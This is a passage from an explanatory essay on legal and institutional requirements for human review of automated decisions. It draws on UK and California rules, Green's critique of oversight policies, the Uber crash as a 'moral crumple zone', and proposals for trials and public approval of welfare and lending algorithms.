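If the reviewer meets all three conditions, these rules do not apply to the technology. Otherwise, the business must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

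Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful.

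The British law also gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A British lender can often automate a decision openly if it provides these safeguards, so it has less reason than a German one to employ a nominal reviewer.

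The AI Act excludes military systems. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment, but it does not require anyone to approve each strike. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to activate a weapon. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 is a separate document, so its shift towards monitoring does not itself amend the directive, though the directive's wording is loose enough to allow it.

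### Reviewing a loan in five seconds

Suppose a loan officer has full authority to change the software's recommendations but confirms each refusal in five seconds, after reading only the score. She meets California's authority requirement and may know what the score means. But she has not analysed the other relevant information, such as the applicant's payslips, so her review does not count as human involvement under California's definition. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself probably counts as the decision, because it determines the outcome in practice.

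The two tests differ more when the officer takes longer.

| What the loan officer does | Human involvement in California? | Automated decision under SCHUFA? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the score and confirms it in five seconds | No | Probably |
| Reads the whole file for ten minutes but always defers to the score | Probably | Probably |
| Reads the whole file and nearly always agrees with an accurate score | Yes | Unclear |

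California's definition concerns what the reviewer knows, reads and is allowed to do, while the SCHUFA ruling concerns how much the score influences the decision. An officer who studies every file but follows the score because she distrusts her own judgement could therefore meet California's definition and still fail the SCHUFA test.

A fast review can be adequate. If the law forbids lending to anyone under 18 and the applicant is 16, five seconds is long enough to check the only relevant fact. To judge a review, a regulator would need to know both how long the file was open and what the decision depended on. But neither fact shows whether the loan officer would have noticed an error.

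### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green objects that such rules demand something people cannot reliably do. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about criminal-justice risk scores and the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County.

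Some of these policies restrict decisions made without a human. Others emphasise that officials must remain free to depart from the algorithm's output, and the strictest require human input to be meaningful. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use face recognition for high-impact decisions only if people meaningfully review those decisions.

Green argues that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions does little if an office can satisfy it with a nominal reviewer. Letting people overrule an algorithm is not much help if they often reject its good advice and accept its bad advice. Requiring "meaningful" input does not tell an office how to make people better at judging an algorithm. Yet each policy lets a government adopt an algorithm on the assumption that somebody will catch its mistakes.

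He concludes that oversight requirements give the public a false sense of security and legitimise flawed systems. The requirements also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. A vendor can describe its software as mere advice, and the agency can point out that a caseworker made the decision.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably is strongest for reviewers who have little time and see only the system's output. It is weaker for people such as Allegheny County's call-takers, who heard the caller's account and tended not to follow faulty scores. A law could require that reviewers have that kind of independent information.

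It is harder to establish whether oversight requirements legitimise bad systems, because that depends on whether governments would have rejected those systems without the promise of human review. A survey of policies cannot show this, but it does show how often policymakers treat human review as a reason to permit an algorithm.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human operator, such as a reviewer, can take the blame after an accident even though the operator had little control over the system that failed. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

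In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. An Uber employee was at the wheel to intervene. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the crash from the official investigation. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without requiring any action from the employee. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software could not recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk and kept reclassifying her. The software first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about the time it takes a person to react.

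The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so Chiodo and colleagues overstate the case when they write that it escaped all legal liability.

The operator was also partly to blame. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against the inattention that long, uneventful drives encourage. Only the operator faced a criminal charge, although Uber had chosen both the software and her working conditions.

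A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal faces less legal risk. Under the GDPR, a claimant can seek compensation from the organisation responsible for the data processing, and fines under the AI Act fall mainly on providers and deployers. But Corrêa and colleagues note that the AI Act does not directly regulate liability for harm. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not an unpaid benefit. Even if the office pays compensation, it can discipline the caseworker and leave the software unchanged.

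### How the reviewer's place limits what she can correct

Chiodo and colleagues use the mathematics of computation to compare the roles a reviewer can have. They treat her as an *oracle*, an outside source that a program can consult while it runs. The roles differ in how often the program consults her and what her answers can change. In simplified notation, let $x$ be a claimant's file, $A$ the system and $h$ the reviewer's judgement.

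| Arrangement | Result | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | $A(x)$, or nothing if she stops it | She can block a refusal but cannot replace it |
| Endpoint action | $h(A(x))$ | The system finishes its work and she makes the final choice from what it gives her |
| Involved interaction | $A$ and $h$ exchange results repeatedly | The system asks whether the claimant still has the job, then recalculates |

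In trivial monitoring, the reviewer can stop the program but cannot otherwise affect its result. Chiodo and colleagues treat a stopped program as producing no output. But in a real office, how much the reviewer can achieve depends on what happens when the program is stopped, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

The formula for endpoint action shows the limit of reviewing only a finished output. If the system gives two claimants the same output, a reviewer who uses nothing else has no basis for treating them differently. In the earlier example of two €1,400 wages, one current and one four months old, she cannot tell which refusal is wrong, however careful she is, unless she gets the date, another document or a way to question the system.

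Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law focuses too much on the end of the process. For high-stakes decisions, they want the law to require at least endpoint action, and preferably involved interaction, in which the reviewer can influence the calculation before it is complete. For example, an office could ask its caseworkers whether a record is out of date before scoring the claim.

More involvement also means more work for reviewers, which can tire them. In theory, a system could replace 20 yes/no questions with a single list of every combination of answers, but that list would have $2^{20}$ entries, or more than a million. Computation theory can show what a reviewer's answers could change, but not whether a tired reviewer would give useful answers.

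Chiodo and colleagues also see an unavoidable trade-off between influence and clear responsibility. If a caseworker makes one choice at the end, her part in a mistake is easy to identify. If she and the system exchange 30 questions and answers, each affecting the next, even a complete log may not show which one caused the mistake.

Courts can sometimes divide liability without identifying the cause. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma to let victims recover the full amount from any one responsible employer.

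The later rule may suit a wrongly refused claimant better, because she would not have to work out how much the supplier, the data agency and the office each contributed to the refusal. The office could compensate her and then seek a share from the others. Dividing the compensation among them would still be difficult, because it is harder to compare a wrong wage record with an overloaded caseworker than to compare one period of asbestos exposure with another.

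### Stricter guidance and compulsory tests

Green's criticism might apply only to badly specified oversight. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a more demanding form of oversight. It is practical guidance, not a legal interpretation, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions rather than national benefits offices.

The guidance expects overseers to improve the system's decisions, and it says a decision can still be automated even if a person makes the final choice. Where staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is operating autonomously and apply effective oversight, for which a signature alone would not be enough.

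It also challenges the assumptions that reviewers have enough authority and that systems will hand over difficult cases. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. Experts in this position lack causal power, however well they understand the problem.

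The EDPS recommends that a benefits system alert a person when recorded income conflicts with what the claimant has declared. In the original example, the woman's application could have triggered such an alert if it mentioned that she had lost her job. The caseworker would then have seen the two conflicting incomes before he saw a proposed refusal. The guidance also recommends showing confidence scores and reasons for each output, though the experimental evidence for doing so is weaker.

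An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommends that regulators require randomised trials for each high-risk application before allowing its use, to test whether human overseers use good advice and correct bad advice. If a system had biases that human oversight could not prevent, nobody could deploy it in that form. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that some hiring and lending systems would fail. The final AI Act does not require such trials.

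A welfare office could run one by randomly dividing files between caseworkers who see the system's recommendation and caseworkers who don't. A separate panel would determine the right answers. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracy rates the office expects in the two groups, the number of files it needs in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 85% at the usual standard of statistical significance, the office needs about 250 files per group. At 20 minutes each, these would take caseworkers about 167 hours in total, plus the panel's time. To have the same chance of detecting an improvement from 85% to 87%, the office needs about 4,700 files per group, or over 3,000 hours of work. These figures assume that the results are independent, so a trial with only a few caseworkers would need more files.

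A small municipality could not run the larger trial alone, but 50 municipalities using the same software could share it and contribute fewer than 200 files each. The trial would have to use realistic workloads, since a caseworker who reviews ten files a day for a trial may do much better than one who reviews 60. It should also test for synergy by comparing the caseworkers' final decisions with the system's own recommendations. A supplier's update could make the results obsolete within months.

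### Public approval before use

Green proposes that agencies decide whether to use an algorithm before asking anyone to oversee it. He rejects both a general ban on government algorithms and letting them run without people. Under *institutional oversight*, his proposal, an agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for a high-stakes decision. It must show that the algorithm improves human decisions and that evidence supports its planned form of human oversight. The agency may not adopt an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is untrustworthy or does not suit the decision, even with a human reviewer. The agency then publishes its justification, and cannot use the algorithm until the public review process has approved it.

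In the welfare example, the municipality would have to explain why a score for likely ineligibility is suitable for deciding who gets income support. It would publish test results for people who had recently lost jobs and describe what happens to refused files. Residents and claimants' organisations could challenge the lack of a provisional payment option before anyone depended on the system. If elected councillors then approved the system, they would share responsibility for it, and the municipality would find it harder to blame a caseworker for following the approved procedure.

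Waiting for approval can also cause harm. Suppose caseworkers decide 10,000 claims a year and are right 75% of the time alone, but would be right 85% of the time with the system. A year's delay would then lead to 1,000 more wrong decisions. The municipality cannot know these figures before testing, but it could test the system on closed files without affecting anyone. This would show how accurate the recommendations are, though not how caseworkers will respond to them after a year of use.

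Updates create a similar problem. If a supplier changes its language model four times a year, voting on every version may be impractical, but voting only on the first would leave the municipality using versions that nobody had approved. The municipality could require another vote only when error rates or the system's purpose change beyond a limit set in advance.

Democratic approval does not necessarily protect claimants either. They are a minority in most towns, and a council elected to cut spending might knowingly approve a system that refuses too many of them. Green's proposed ban on algorithms that violate fundamental rights would help only if a court or another independent body could enforce it against the council. His proposal covers government agencies, so private lenders would need separate rules.

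The councillors would also be overseers with formal authority and limited time. If the agency that wanted the software wrote them a 200-page justification, they might approve the software for the same reason that Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior approves a project. A council could pay an independent team to test the system on old files chosen by claimants' organisations, and refuse to vote until it had seen the results.
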